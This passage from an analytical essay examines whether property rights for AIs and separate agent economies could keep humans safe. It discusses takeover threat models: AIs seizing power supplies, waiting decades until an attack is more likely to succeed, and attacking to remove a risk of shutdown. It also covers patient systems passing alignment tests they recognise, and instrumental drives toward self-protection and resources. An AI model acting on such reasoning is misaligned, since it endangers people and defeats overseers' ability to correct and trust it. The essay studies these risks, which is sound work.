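Salib and Goldstein agree that rights for AIs would stop protecting people who had nothing left to sell. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, and they accept that it fails if AIs are short of energy, which people also need. An AI in that position would do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". People could sell their resources instead of their work, but that would protect them only until the resources were sold.

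An AI that could defeat humanity with little loss or risk to itself would have no reason to trade. The article argues that such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because it would need to win before people could destroy anything it wanted. People might even prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, which would harm the AIs much more than it harmed people.

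The greatest risk in the proposal is that AIs would use their rights to become powerful enough that they no longer needed peace with humans. An AI could trade peacefully for years while buying more computing power and weapons, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. AIs would also have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Property makes such rules easier to enforce, because a court can fine an AI that has money. The fines would have to reflect how far a breach helped the AI to escape control, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone.

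They want AIs to have these rights before AIs are strong enough to threaten people, and preferably as soon as AIs can use the rights sensibly. People could still force weaker AIs to work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of good faith. The article argues that people would readily override the rights after a frightening attack by AIs, in reply to critics who might worry that society could never take them back. But the risk of losing the rights this way makes the sign of good faith less convincing, since an AI that had always behaved well could lose everything because another AI behaved badly.

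The proposal works least well if the AI and human economies are separate. It gives AIs and humans a reason to keep the peace by making trade between them valuable, but AIs that traded almost entirely with one another would lose little by attacking their few human customers.

### People as pensioners

Dwarkesh Patel's argument in the first essay of the series *Classical Liberal AGI* requires people to be useful mainly at the start. He says people own the computers, capital and factories, and can do physical work that early AIs will find difficult. AI-run companies could in theory build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow much faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. AIs that worked within human law would therefore outcompete any that went off on their own.

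Patel thinks that people could later live as pensioners do. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income pays roughly 20 per cent of it to support old people. Few would choose to give a 70-year-old stranger that much, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. Workers might leave if the tax were 99 per cent or if the law barred them from working, and Patel doesn't want to put AIs in that position.

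The claim about competition is convincing while people own most of what a growing company needs, but it weakens as AIs build their own factories and power stations. If the AI economy also outgrew the human one, an AI that left would give up access to a shrinking share of the world's output, and the tax that people could charge would fall too. Patel warns that growth could move to places with few taxes or controls if countries such as the United States made AI too difficult to use.

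Workers also support pensioners for reasons that may not apply to AIs. Workers have elderly parents, and most expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners can vote, and one reader of the essay doubted that people could keep that kind of political influence after losing their economic power.

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the comparison in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked a class of undergraduates what sort of future robots they would like, and most wanted them weak, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson thought this was a mistake, because someone choosing a country to retire in would look for low prices and laws that protected them from theft, rather than for sickly inhabitants or people who answered a survey about values in the right way. If highly capable robots used the same law among themselves as with people, human savings could buy a comfortable life in a very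 rich world.

The main alternative to Hanson's proposal at the time was for developers to make sure AIs have good values. The philosopher David Chalmers had described AIs with provably benign values as an ideal. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson preferred contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thought this would be easier than proving that no later generation would ever develop values its elders disliked. But someone would have to enforce these contracts after the older generation had lost its power. People who shared the Earth with AIs would also have nowhere else to go if the law changed, whereas a retiree abroad can move again.

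### Why AIs might fear a precedent

Assadi tries to explain why powerful AIs would keep a law that protected useless people. He regards secure property as a focal point, meaning an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to. His example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone would wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, so even those who took the property would find less to buy.

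Alaska is not an especially hard test, because its wealth would come to only about $3,000 each if divided among the other 340 million or so Americans, many of whom have friends or relatives there. In the AXRP interview, Assadi also gives the example of the Bolsheviks, who seized Russian industry and took grain from peasants between 1918 and 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest fell by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for some of this. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who produced the food and goods. Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that taking property from people who produced nothing wouldn't discourage any useful work.

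Assadi argues that AIs will become obsolete too. Three generations of AI might be working side by side after people have stopped. The oldest would still have jobs, but its members could see that better models would eventually replace them, leaving them to live on their savings as people do. If AIs established that the strong may rob anyone who is no longer useful, the oldest generation would be among the next victims. This gives each AI a selfish reason to protect human property, even if it has no sympathy for people and never trades with them.

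Assadi thinks that even AIs confident they would never become obsolete could fear a strike by the others. Filan imagined a case in which these confident AIs did 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones did the rest. The stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for people. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first, and that the conquerors would have to build replacements for them because the economy would always need small, cheap models for repetitive work.

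He also denies that respect for property depends on human instinct. Hunter-gatherers expected good hunters to share their kills, and they mocked, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused. Large private fortunes became secure only in later societies that needed such fortunes to be secure, so AIs could also respect property without sharing human feelings.

To protect human property, the fear of setting a precedent would have to outweigh what AIs could gain by taking it. Suppose AIs divide all human property among themselves in proportion to what each already owns. If people own a fifth of everything, each AI becomes a quarter richer, so it gains on average unless the theft adds more than 20 percentage points to its own risk of losing everything later. If people own 0.05 per cent, any added risk above 1 in 2,000 is enough to deter it. On this reasoning, people become safer as the AI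 economy outgrows theirs, because taking their property would add proportionally less to each AI's wealth.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. People might own land or power sites worth far more to AIs than those assets' share of total wealth suggests. The AIs that organised the theft might also keep most of the proceeds, as the Georgians who won Cherokee farms did, while everyone bore the added risk.

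### Three other rules that AIs could adopt

Assadi considers three alternatives to the present system of property. The first is a single superintelligent AI that owns everything. With no other AIs to worry about, it would not be restrained by the fear of setting a precedent. He thinks this could happen if advances in AI sped up AI research itself. Researchers measure this possibility with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Assadi gives this about a 50 per cent chance on recent data, but notes that recent progress also relied on more chips and more data, which would be hard to add during a sudden acceleration. He therefore puts the chance of such an acceleration at 5 to 10 per cent.

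He made that estimate in January 2026, noting that leading models still struggled to book a flight. He expects AIs to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, so that they get used to human property law while they still need people. AI has improved quickly since then, which may leave less time for them to do so.

Under the second alternative, property would belong only to AIs with superhuman powers of coordination. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly, which would let them keep order among themselves without property rights. Even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information from each other or can't bind their future selves. Showing each other their code might not help, since neural networks are hard to understand. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce a treaty between them, but one might hide a weakness in it.

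He also argues that better coordination doesn't usually lead to robbery. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of workers with methods that a man selling ice cream on a beach might never understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. But a government stronger than Amazon also protects the seller. In an economy run by AIs, other AIs would have to provide that protection.

Whether property rights for AIs would protect human property depends on how many independent AIs there are. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of a model may count as one decision-maker if they share their goals and can coordinate, and their game has only one AI player. The blog essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that three agents with half of all power could organise a takeover much more easily than millions of agents could. If a handful of models did most of the world's work, a private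 agreement among them might be enough for a takeover. But good coordination could also help people by making it easier for honest AIs to punish a thief.

### Could the rule exclude only humans?

The third alternative is that AIs protect one another's property and take everyone else's. Assadi asks why AIs would side with each other against humans. Most possible divisions between groups never lead to war, and future conflicts might be between mixed groups of people and AIs. He thinks that denying AIs any rights would make a division between AIs and humans more likely, because all AIs would then share a grievance. In Haiti, for example, the first ruler after the slave revolt ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

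*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a large majority to side with anyone whom a smaller group tries to dominate. Conspirators find it hard to break that promise because they have to recruit most of the majority before anyone reports them. They also have to worry about becoming victims themselves. An obvious dividing line between groups weakens both protections. Everyone can guess, without any plotting, which side the others will take, and robbing one side looks like a special case that nobody will repeat. For example, white settlers' property became more secure while Native Americans were losing theirs.

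The essay therefore recommends a wide range of AIs, mixtures of people and machines, and many small friendships and trades between people and AIs. It warns that giving the two groups separate laws from the start, "like foreign nations", would be terrible. By this argument, separate economies would weaken the protection for human property. Tegmark's zones separate people from AIs geographically, and Korinek's human reservation separates them by law, forbidding people to sell land to AIs.

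Such a ban would at least stop AIs from buying up the land, which they could do if they had the same property rights as people. Lawmakers would have to either distinguish more clearly between AIs and people or let the market push people out.

Animals are the most familiar example of a group that a stronger one excludes from property. Assadi doesn't think they are a good guide, because an ant can't understand an offer of wages, whereas people can make contracts with AIs. When Filan replied that animals surely have some sense of not wanting to die, Assadi said animals don't respect that wish in others. He thought people might treat animals better if animals had never killed each other or us, though he admitted he had no idea.

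Filan's better objection was that if the fear of a precedent is so powerful, people should stop killing pigs in case AIs later treat people the same way. Assadi answered that most people have never considered this, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Some people have considered it, though. Filan said that vegetarians are probably more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. This is weak evidence, since eating pork is unlikely to affect what an AI does decades later, but it suggests that expecting a stronger successor doesn't by itself make people kinder to weaker beings.

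### Taking property without breaking the law

Fear of setting a precedent mainly deters sudden and total theft. The other 49 states don't confiscate Alaska, but Congress taxes Alaskans every year without causing economic collapse. AIs that controlled the law could take human property gradually through taxes.

In Korinek's energy example, one unit of energy a year can keep a person alive or run ten machines that together earn $50,000. Suppose the government taxes everyone who holds a unit at 60 per cent of its market value, or $30,000. The machines' owner can pay and still keep $20,000. A person who earns $20,000 from her work can't pay, so she has to sell the energy she lives on. The law treats both owners alike, so it gives no AI reason to think its own property will be taken next. The tax also doesn't discourage production the way seizing grain did, because the supply of a fixed factor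 doesn't shrink when its owners pay tax. The person could keep her energy if the government shared the revenue with people like her, but that depends on whether people still have influence over the government.

Assadi accepts that taking part of people's property can be rational. He expects AIs to own most property eventually whatever we do, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and says that people might be left with less than they were due after one. In the AXRP interview, he put the risk of human extinction or slavery at about 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. Because this measure covers only extinction and slavery, a world in which people kept a tenth of their land would count as a success.

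The same problem affects how much political power AIs should have. Hanson compares robots to immigrants and accepts one ordinary reason for caution, that many new voters could overturn the law everyone relies on. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs. They note that foreigners without a vote usually keep their property, because a country that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them. People who lived only on rents couldn't count on that restraint if AIs made the laws, because the AIs would lose little by taxing the rents away.

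### Who would agree to this?

Companies would have less reason to build AIs that could keep their own wages. Filan asked whether property rights for AIs are secretly a proposal to pause AI development. Assadi considers the weaker incentive an advantage, because companies would build only AIs that they could trust to repay the cost of training. As a compromise, the law could give the company a share of the AI's earnings. Filan objected that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it behave well in other ways, so the company would hardly need AI property rights for protection. Assadi replied that the values of later AIs may drift even if the first ones are reliable, and that property law would then already be in place.

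Matthew Barnett, who forecast the collapse of human wages, has also argued for giving AIs economic freedom. He argues that an AI with lawful ways to pursue its goals has less reason to revolt. Salib and Goldstein expected this kind of argument to persuade people more easily than one based on AI suffering, because people would get safety in return.

Opposition was nevertheless strong in late 2026. Catholic World News (October 2026), in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, reported that Pope Leo XIV had warned that legal personhood for AIs could make it harder to see which humans were responsible for the AIs' actions. This objection applies even if AIs never suffer. A company could let an AI with few assets take a risk, then leave the victims to sue the AI. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by keeping developers liable or by requiring AIs to carry insurance.

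Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is more worried that models trained to believe their welfare matters will become very hard to control (TechSpot, December 2026, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*). He was criticizing Anthropic's concern for its models' welfare, but a similar worry applies to property rights. Salib and Goldstein start with AIs that already have goals and ask how to live with them. If developers can still build capable AIs without such goals, training them to want wages and savings could create the conflict that the rights are supposed to prevent. Assadi would give property only to AIs that have consistent desires across many situations, which he thought the models of early 2026 lacked. Someone would have to decide when an AI had passed that test, and its developer would lose money by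 admitting that it had.

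## What AIs would have to want for the separation to last

An AI that feared setting a precedent might respect human property without caring about people, but only if it stood to lose more than it could gain by taking it. What it could gain depends on its goals. Its goals matter most once it can easily take property, because a weak AI has to respect other people's property whatever it wants.

Some goals need only limited resources. An AI might want to keep one library's records accurate, or to catalogue every star visible from Chile. Once it has enough computers and electricity for that, another power station wouldn't help, so it has no reason to take one even if nobody would stop it. An AI like this would be the best kind for a separate human economy to exist alongside, unless it thinks people might switch it off one day. It may then want extra land and energy as a reserve, or may want to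 disarm people.

Other goals, such as making money, extending scientific knowledge or producing copies of oneself, always gain from more resources. The best-known example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that sets out to make paperclips and ends up using all the world's resources for them. It has nothing against people, but it would leave their land alone only as long as taking it would mean making fewer paperclips overall.

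An AI whose goals include human welfare might protect people but still end the separation. If it wanted people to be healthy, it might take over a valley's badly run farms and water supply. The residents would probably live longer, but they would no longer run their own economy. An AI's other aims can also outweigh its concern for people. Suppose an AI values each human life at 50 points, and the energy that supports one person would be worth 10 points in its own projects. It would leave that energy alone, but would take it if better machines raised the energy's value to 60 points. The separation would be safe with this AI only if it also valued people's control over their own property, and if that concern kept pace with the value it could get from the resources.

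An AI loyal to its owner would leave the owner's land alone and treat everyone else's as the owner would. Some owners would want to take that land, as the Georgians wanted Cherokee farms. If the owner is an investment fund seeking the highest possible return, a loyal AI would take on that open-ended goal. An economy of loyal AIs would also be less separate than it looked, because its profits would belong to people, though perhaps to very few of them.

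### Why so many goals lead to land and energy

Many open-ended goals sound harmless. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would try to protect themselves, prevent changes to their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if they didn't value any of this for its own sake. An AI that wants to design safer bridges can test twice as many designs with twice the computing power, and computers need electricity and land. An AI that wants to cure every disease of wheat could use the same computers and land. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a few goals as "instrumental to almost all possible final goals".

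By this argument, AIs have a reason to acquire land and energy, but other reasons may outweigh it. An AI bridge designer that also cares about obeying the law might acquire only what it can buy. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so developers could counteract them if they knew how. The argument also depends on AIs pursuing their goals consistently, and Assadi thought the models of early 2026 lacked consistent desires.

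### A certain share or a gamble on everything

How likely an attack on people's property must be to succeed before AIs would choose it depends on their attitude to risk. Suppose AIs that act together hold 80 of the world's 100 units of land and energy, and people hold the other 20. The AIs can keep their 80 units for certain, or attack. If the attack succeeds, they have all 100 units, and if it fails, they have none.

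| What the AIs value | Keeping 80 units | Attack with an 85% chance of success | Attack with a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 80 | 85 | 99 |
| The square root of their holdings | 8.94 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Having at least 30 units | 1 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

AIs that value every unit equally will attack once their chance of success exceeds 80 per cent. AIs that value the square root of their holdings are risk-averse, because each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, and they will wait until the chance exceeds 89 per cent. Risk aversion therefore delays the attack but does not rule it out. AIs that need only 30 units gain nothing from attacking at any odds, unless they feel threatened. If they thought people had a 3 per cent chance of shutting them down one day, peace would give them a 97 per cent chance of keeping their 30 units, and they would prefer an attack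 with a 99 per cent chance of removing the threat.

Patience makes peace more valuable to AIs while there is trade to lose, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, but it also makes them more willing to wait for better odds of a successful attack. Suppose an attack has an 85 per cent chance of success today and will have a 99 per cent chance in 20 years. AIs that value every unit equally could attack now and expect to use 85 units a year from then on, or they could use 80 a year for 20 years, then attack and expect 99 a year after that. If they discount the future by less than about 7 per cent a year, they will wait, and people will have 20 years of peace before an attack that is more likely to succeed.

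### Machines that make too many machines

Developers could try to build only AIs with modest goals. But AIs increasingly help build other AIs, and a successor may differ from the system that produced it. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study how a competitive market would affect such differences.

In the model, firms combine machines with electricity, which is in fixed supply, to produce either consumption goods for people or new machines. People own the firms and the electricity, and firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. The machine's software determines how its output is divided. The program is a single number, h. The machine makes h new machines first and uses any remaining capacity for consumption goods. Each new machine carries a copy of the program.

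In an invented version with 100 units of electricity, a machine that receives e units produces 4e/(e + 1) units of output before it wears out, and a new machine takes 1 unit of output to make. People can consume the most when there are 100 machines. Each machine then gets 1 unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output, one to replace itself and one for people, who consume 100 units in all. At the other extreme, 300 machines each get a third of a unit of electricity and produce 1 unit of output, all of which goes to replacing them, so people get nothing.

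Ely and Szentes look for competitive equilibria, in which prices balance supply and demand and no firm can profit by changing its plans. They then test whether each equilibrium is evolutionarily stable by supposing that a copying error alters the programs of a few machines, too few to affect prices. The equilibrium is stable if the altered machines die out or stay rare, and unstable if they multiply faster than the ordinary ones.

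Suppose an error produces some machines with h = 1.1. Each makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 units of goods. If they started as one machine in a million and nothing else changed, they would be as numerous as ordinary machines after about 145 generations. The altered machines become common only because they make more copies, without wanting to take over.

Whether the market stops altered machines from spreading depends on what buyers can see. If buyers can read every program, each type of machine can have its own price. When machines with h above 1 sell for nothing, a firm that runs one earns 0.9 from consumption goods and pays 1 for electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged. The altered machines disappear, and people keep their 100 units. But even with readable programs, the alteration would spread if every type of machine sold for 1, because firms would earn as much from altered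 machines as from ordinary ones.

If buyers cannot tell programs apart, all machines get the same electricity and those with altered programs spread. In the only stable equilibrium, people consume nothing. They still own all the electricity, but its price is zero. Reintroducing the original machines wouldn't help, because each machine in that economy gets only enough electricity to replace itself.

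### Nearly perfect monitoring

In the intermediate case, buyers see, with some error, how many machines a seller's machine has made. Ely and Szentes prove that with any error, however small, the only stable equilibrium is again the one with no human consumption.

To see why, suppose readings are wrong by at most 0.05 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily rarer. Buyers know that an ordinary machine never gives a reading above 1.05. Suppose they respond to any reading above 1.05 with the harshest treatment possible, destroying all of that machine's offspring.

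| Extra copies an altered machine makes | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | dies out at once |
| 1% | 2% | −1% |
| 0.25% | 0.125% | +0.12% |

Halving the alteration halves the advantage in copying but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. A small enough alteration therefore always spreads.

It may spread very slowly, however. At 0.12 per cent a generation, altered machines would take about 11,000 generations to grow from one in a million to half of the total. That is about 11,000 years for robots that last a year, but only about 15 months for software that copies itself every hour. Ely and Szentes show which equilibria are stable, but not how long an economy would take to move between them.

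The theorem also depends on how likely the largest errors are. If every error up to 0.05 were equally likely, a machine that made 1 per cent more copies would face a 10 per cent chance of detection, and destroying its offspring would contain it. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the likelihood of an error has no sudden jumps as its size changes. Buyers in their model also judge each machine by a single reading. If they could trace its ancestry and average a thousand readings, they could detect even an excess of 0.25 per cent.

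Other assumptions probably make the outcome more extreme than it would be in practice. Nobody in the model can repair a program, and electricity is useless without machines. Real people could still grow potatoes by hand if they kept their land. But people in the model also never lose the power to unplug machines, and the machines never plot against anyone. Ely and Szentes expect that more sophisticated machines would spread more easily.

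In the model, people keep their title to everything and still end up with nothing to consume, a problem that property law alone can't solve. Copying also slowly changes the AIs' goals, which makes those goals a quasi-parameter in Greif and Laitin's sense.

### Who decides which AIs multiply

Ely and Szentes's machines compete only with one another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that AIs may have an evolutionary advantage over people. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply, argues that as long as people choose which AIs to keep, they can select for docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market probably wouldn't favour selfish AIs. But it agrees that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

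The firms in Ely and Szentes's model try to select useful machines, but they fail because each machine's program determines how many copies it makes. A farmer who decides which cows breed can produce tame cattle without reading their genes. Today's developers are more like the farmer, because they copy a finished model from a stored file, can check each copy against the original, and decide how many copies to run. They have less control when models write code and choose data for the next generation, because there is no original to check a new model against.

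Separate economies could remove human selection altogether. If AIs bought machines only from other AIs, no customer would pay less for a machine because it made too few of the things people need. AIs might still punish machines that harmed other AIs, but people would have to rely on the goals AIs had when the economies separated.

### Agents that had to pay for energy

*AI Agent Economics* gives some evidence of how present systems behave when resources are scarce. Lingyun Zhang and Shang Shang ran 24 small simulated worlds for up to 25 days each. Every world contained six initially identical agents that ran on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to keep running, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units, and automatic checkers confirmed the solutions. An agent that earned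 and received nothing would shut down within 13 days.

The agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and give energy away, but nobody told them what economic strategy to follow. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, they solved 62 puzzles, earned 944 units of energy and made 86 transfers totalling about 135 units. Thirty-four transfers went to agents without enough energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of these covered the shortfall. Two worlds had no transfers. In an extra world without puzzles, the agents talked and voted but never gave one another energy, though one world is weak evidence.

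In half of the main worlds, an elected agent decided who could work on the puzzles. In the other half, the elected leader had no such power and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality was 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But there were fewer working days when nobody received a puzzle, and the longest periods of exclusion were shorter.

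Some of the variations tested what the agents were trying to achieve. In four worlds, removing the standard instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. In four others, energy became a number on a display, and agents could keep running without it. Agents in these worlds made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matched worlds, but they still contested 89 elections for control of the puzzles and promised access to them 36 times.

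Competition for control therefore continued when survival no longer depended on it, which loosely fits Omohundro's argument. But the researchers had set up the elections, and the models may have been imitating candidates in the human writing they were trained on. The experiments also can't show whether agents would take property when it became easy to do so, because the software enforced every balance and agents had no way to steal each other's energy.

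### Why peaceful behaviour is weak evidence

AI developers face a similar difficulty with the systems they release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment (goals or tendencies that the developer did not intend) running through all their behaviour. The report also listed reasons for doubt. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they became larger. Anthropic had raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

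Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

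In the gambling example, limited capability means a low chance of success. When an attack would probably fail, an AI that values every unit equally and an AI that needs only 30 would both keep the peace, so their behavior doesn't show which is which. No one can count on capabilities staying limited, either. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

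In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) told an audience at Anthropic that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, but that future models were still very worrying. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AIs would try to seize control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training changed its goals or only taught it to pass.

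A long peaceful record would not necessarily show that every AI system wants little enough for the separation to last. Suppose one system in ten has open-ended goals and enough patience to wait 20 years, while the other nine need little. For 19 years, all ten pay for their electricity and honour their contracts. Because they have all behaved alike, an observer trying to identify the dangerous system would still have only a one in ten chance of guessing correctly. Researchers might learn more by giving each system a convincing but fake chance to take something, but a patient system that recognised the test would pass it too.

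## Agent markets now being built, and how separate they are

Companies are already giving AI agents money to spend, and the payment systems and laws that people create for these agents now will partly determine how separate an agent economy can become. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies such economies by permeability, meaning how connected they are to the human economy, and by origin. An economy's origin is deliberate if someone designed it, or spontaneous if it arose because many people adopted agents for their own reasons.

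| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Personal assistants compete for the same hotel room on behalf of their users | Agents settle small debts in computing credits that no shop accepts |
| Deliberate | A city gives residents' assistants credits to bid for places on popular courses | Agents that buy hospital supplies practise with play money in a sealed test |

The hotel example is based on one from Tomašev and colleagues, and the other three illustrate their categories. They suggest that agents in high-risk sectors may need sealed tests first. They also think some separation might arise by itself if people and AIs found it hard to do business with each other. A spontaneous and fully permeable agent economy would in practice just be AI agents taking part in the human economy. Unless something changes, they expect a vast agent economy with a highly permeable boundary to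 emerge by accident.

### Why insulate an agent economy?

The main reason to keep agent markets separate is that agents act too fast for people to supervise them. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of May 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off American shares in 15 minutes. Agents trading computing time, deliveries and electricity could spread a similar failure to things people need before anyone could intervene. Separation also makes fraud less serious, because an agent that learns to cheat in a sealed market can cheat only other agents, not people.

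A special currency for agents could partly insulate the human economy from shocks in agent markets. If the currency lost half its value overnight, a company with 1 per cent of its assets in it would lose 0.5 per cent of its wealth, while a company with 60 per cent would lose 30 per cent. The protection weakens as more business moves into the agent economy. It can never be complete, because a market with no connection to the outside would be useless to people. Agents have to exchange their currency for ordinary money somewhere, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might oversee those exchanges.

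This boundary limits the damage from accidents, while Tegmark's human-only zones and Korinek's human reservation serve other purposes. It wouldn't stop an agent with enough ordinary money from buying a farm.

No single actor controls how permeable the boundary is, because each bank, shop and developer decides whether to deal with agents. Suppose nine banks refuse payments from agents because they fear a crash, and a tenth accepts them. The tenth gets all the agents' business, and customers of the other nine are still exposed to a crash if their employers use the tenth. Each of the nine then has a reason to accept the payments too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and it is one reason they expect a permeable economy by default.

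### Equal budgets and shared missions

People with better agents will probably get better deals, and agents may negotiate far more often than people, so small advantages could add up quickly. To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent would get the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power.

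Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and a fast computer and a medical database are for sale. Ana would pay up to 70 credits for the computer and 20 for the database, while Ben would pay up to 40 for the computer and 60 for the database. If each item sells for 50, Ana buys the computer, Ben buys the database, and both have 50 credits left. Neither would rather have what the other bought, so the result passes Dworkin's envy test.

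Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair result. A more capable agent might bid more cleverly, and people without agents would have nobody bidding for them. One person could also pose as a thousand users to collect a thousand budgets, so the system would need proof that each account belonged to a different human. The budgets would stay equal only if people couldn't freely buy more credits. If Ana could buy another 1,000 with dollars, the auction would favour the rich again. This kind of market therefore needs a barrier between credits and dollars, and anyone with spare dollars has a reason to get around it.

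Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "mission economies", markets that reward agents for working towards a shared goal. A government might, for example, pay credits for each tonne of carbon emissions an agent prevents. They think agents may be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complicated. But an agent might collect the credits without cutting emissions, and success in one mission could damage another, for instance if climate measures slowed growth in poor countries. Such an economy could have its own currency and still serve people, provided people chose the missions and could check the results.

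### What agents buy

None of the main payment systems now in use has equal budgets or a mission. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain research company TRM Labs, describes four emerging standards. Google's AP2 checks that a user has authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets people buy things during a conversation with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, lets software pay other software, and so does x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Dune explains that an agent using MPP can get a spending limit approved in advance and then make many tiny payments within it.

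The name x402 comes from web code 402, "Payment Required". Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* recounts that engineers reserved the code in 1997 for a time when people would routinely pay for web pages. Card fees made such small payments uneconomic, so websites came to rely on advertising.

To buy a weather forecast, for example, an agent now requests it from a server, which replies with code 402 and a price. The agent signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the recording fee. Stripe's standard American fee for an online card payment is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, which on a 5-cent forecast would be about six times the price.

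*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the research company Chainalysis for x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The running total rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and more than 87 per cent of them were for less than 10 cents.

These totals are weak evidence of real demand, because anyone can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost while facilitators cover the fees. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards.

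| Where the money went | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| To the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 21% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 64% |
| To a recipient outside any group they could identify | 15% |

Some payments in the second row may be a company's legitimate internal bookkeeping, but they don't show that anyone outside the company wanted the service. Payments in the first row accounted for 54 per cent of the money, so at most $20.3 million could have been genuine trade. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name. The main public catalogue listed 811 payment addresses for sellers on Base, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

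A genuine purchase may come from an ordinary program on a fixed schedule rather than an AI agent. Hodge counted $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after he removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of AI agents. Hodge assumed that agents buy different things at different prices, so he may have missed agents that repeatedly buy the same thing. Even the full $52.7 million is only about what a large supermarket might sell in a year.

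More recent figures are similarly modest. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,000, over 30 days up to early August 2026. There were about 17,000 buyers and 84,000 sellers, so the average seller took in less than $8. The paper also reports 386,665 agents in public registries. Nearly two-thirds were on one blockchain, which had only one customer review for every 20 agents, so many of the agents there may never have done any business.

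All these figures leave out purchases that agents make by card or through shopping assistants, which could add up to much more. But an assistant that books a family's flights is working in the human economy, so those purchases would be little evidence of a separate one.

### Whose money is it?

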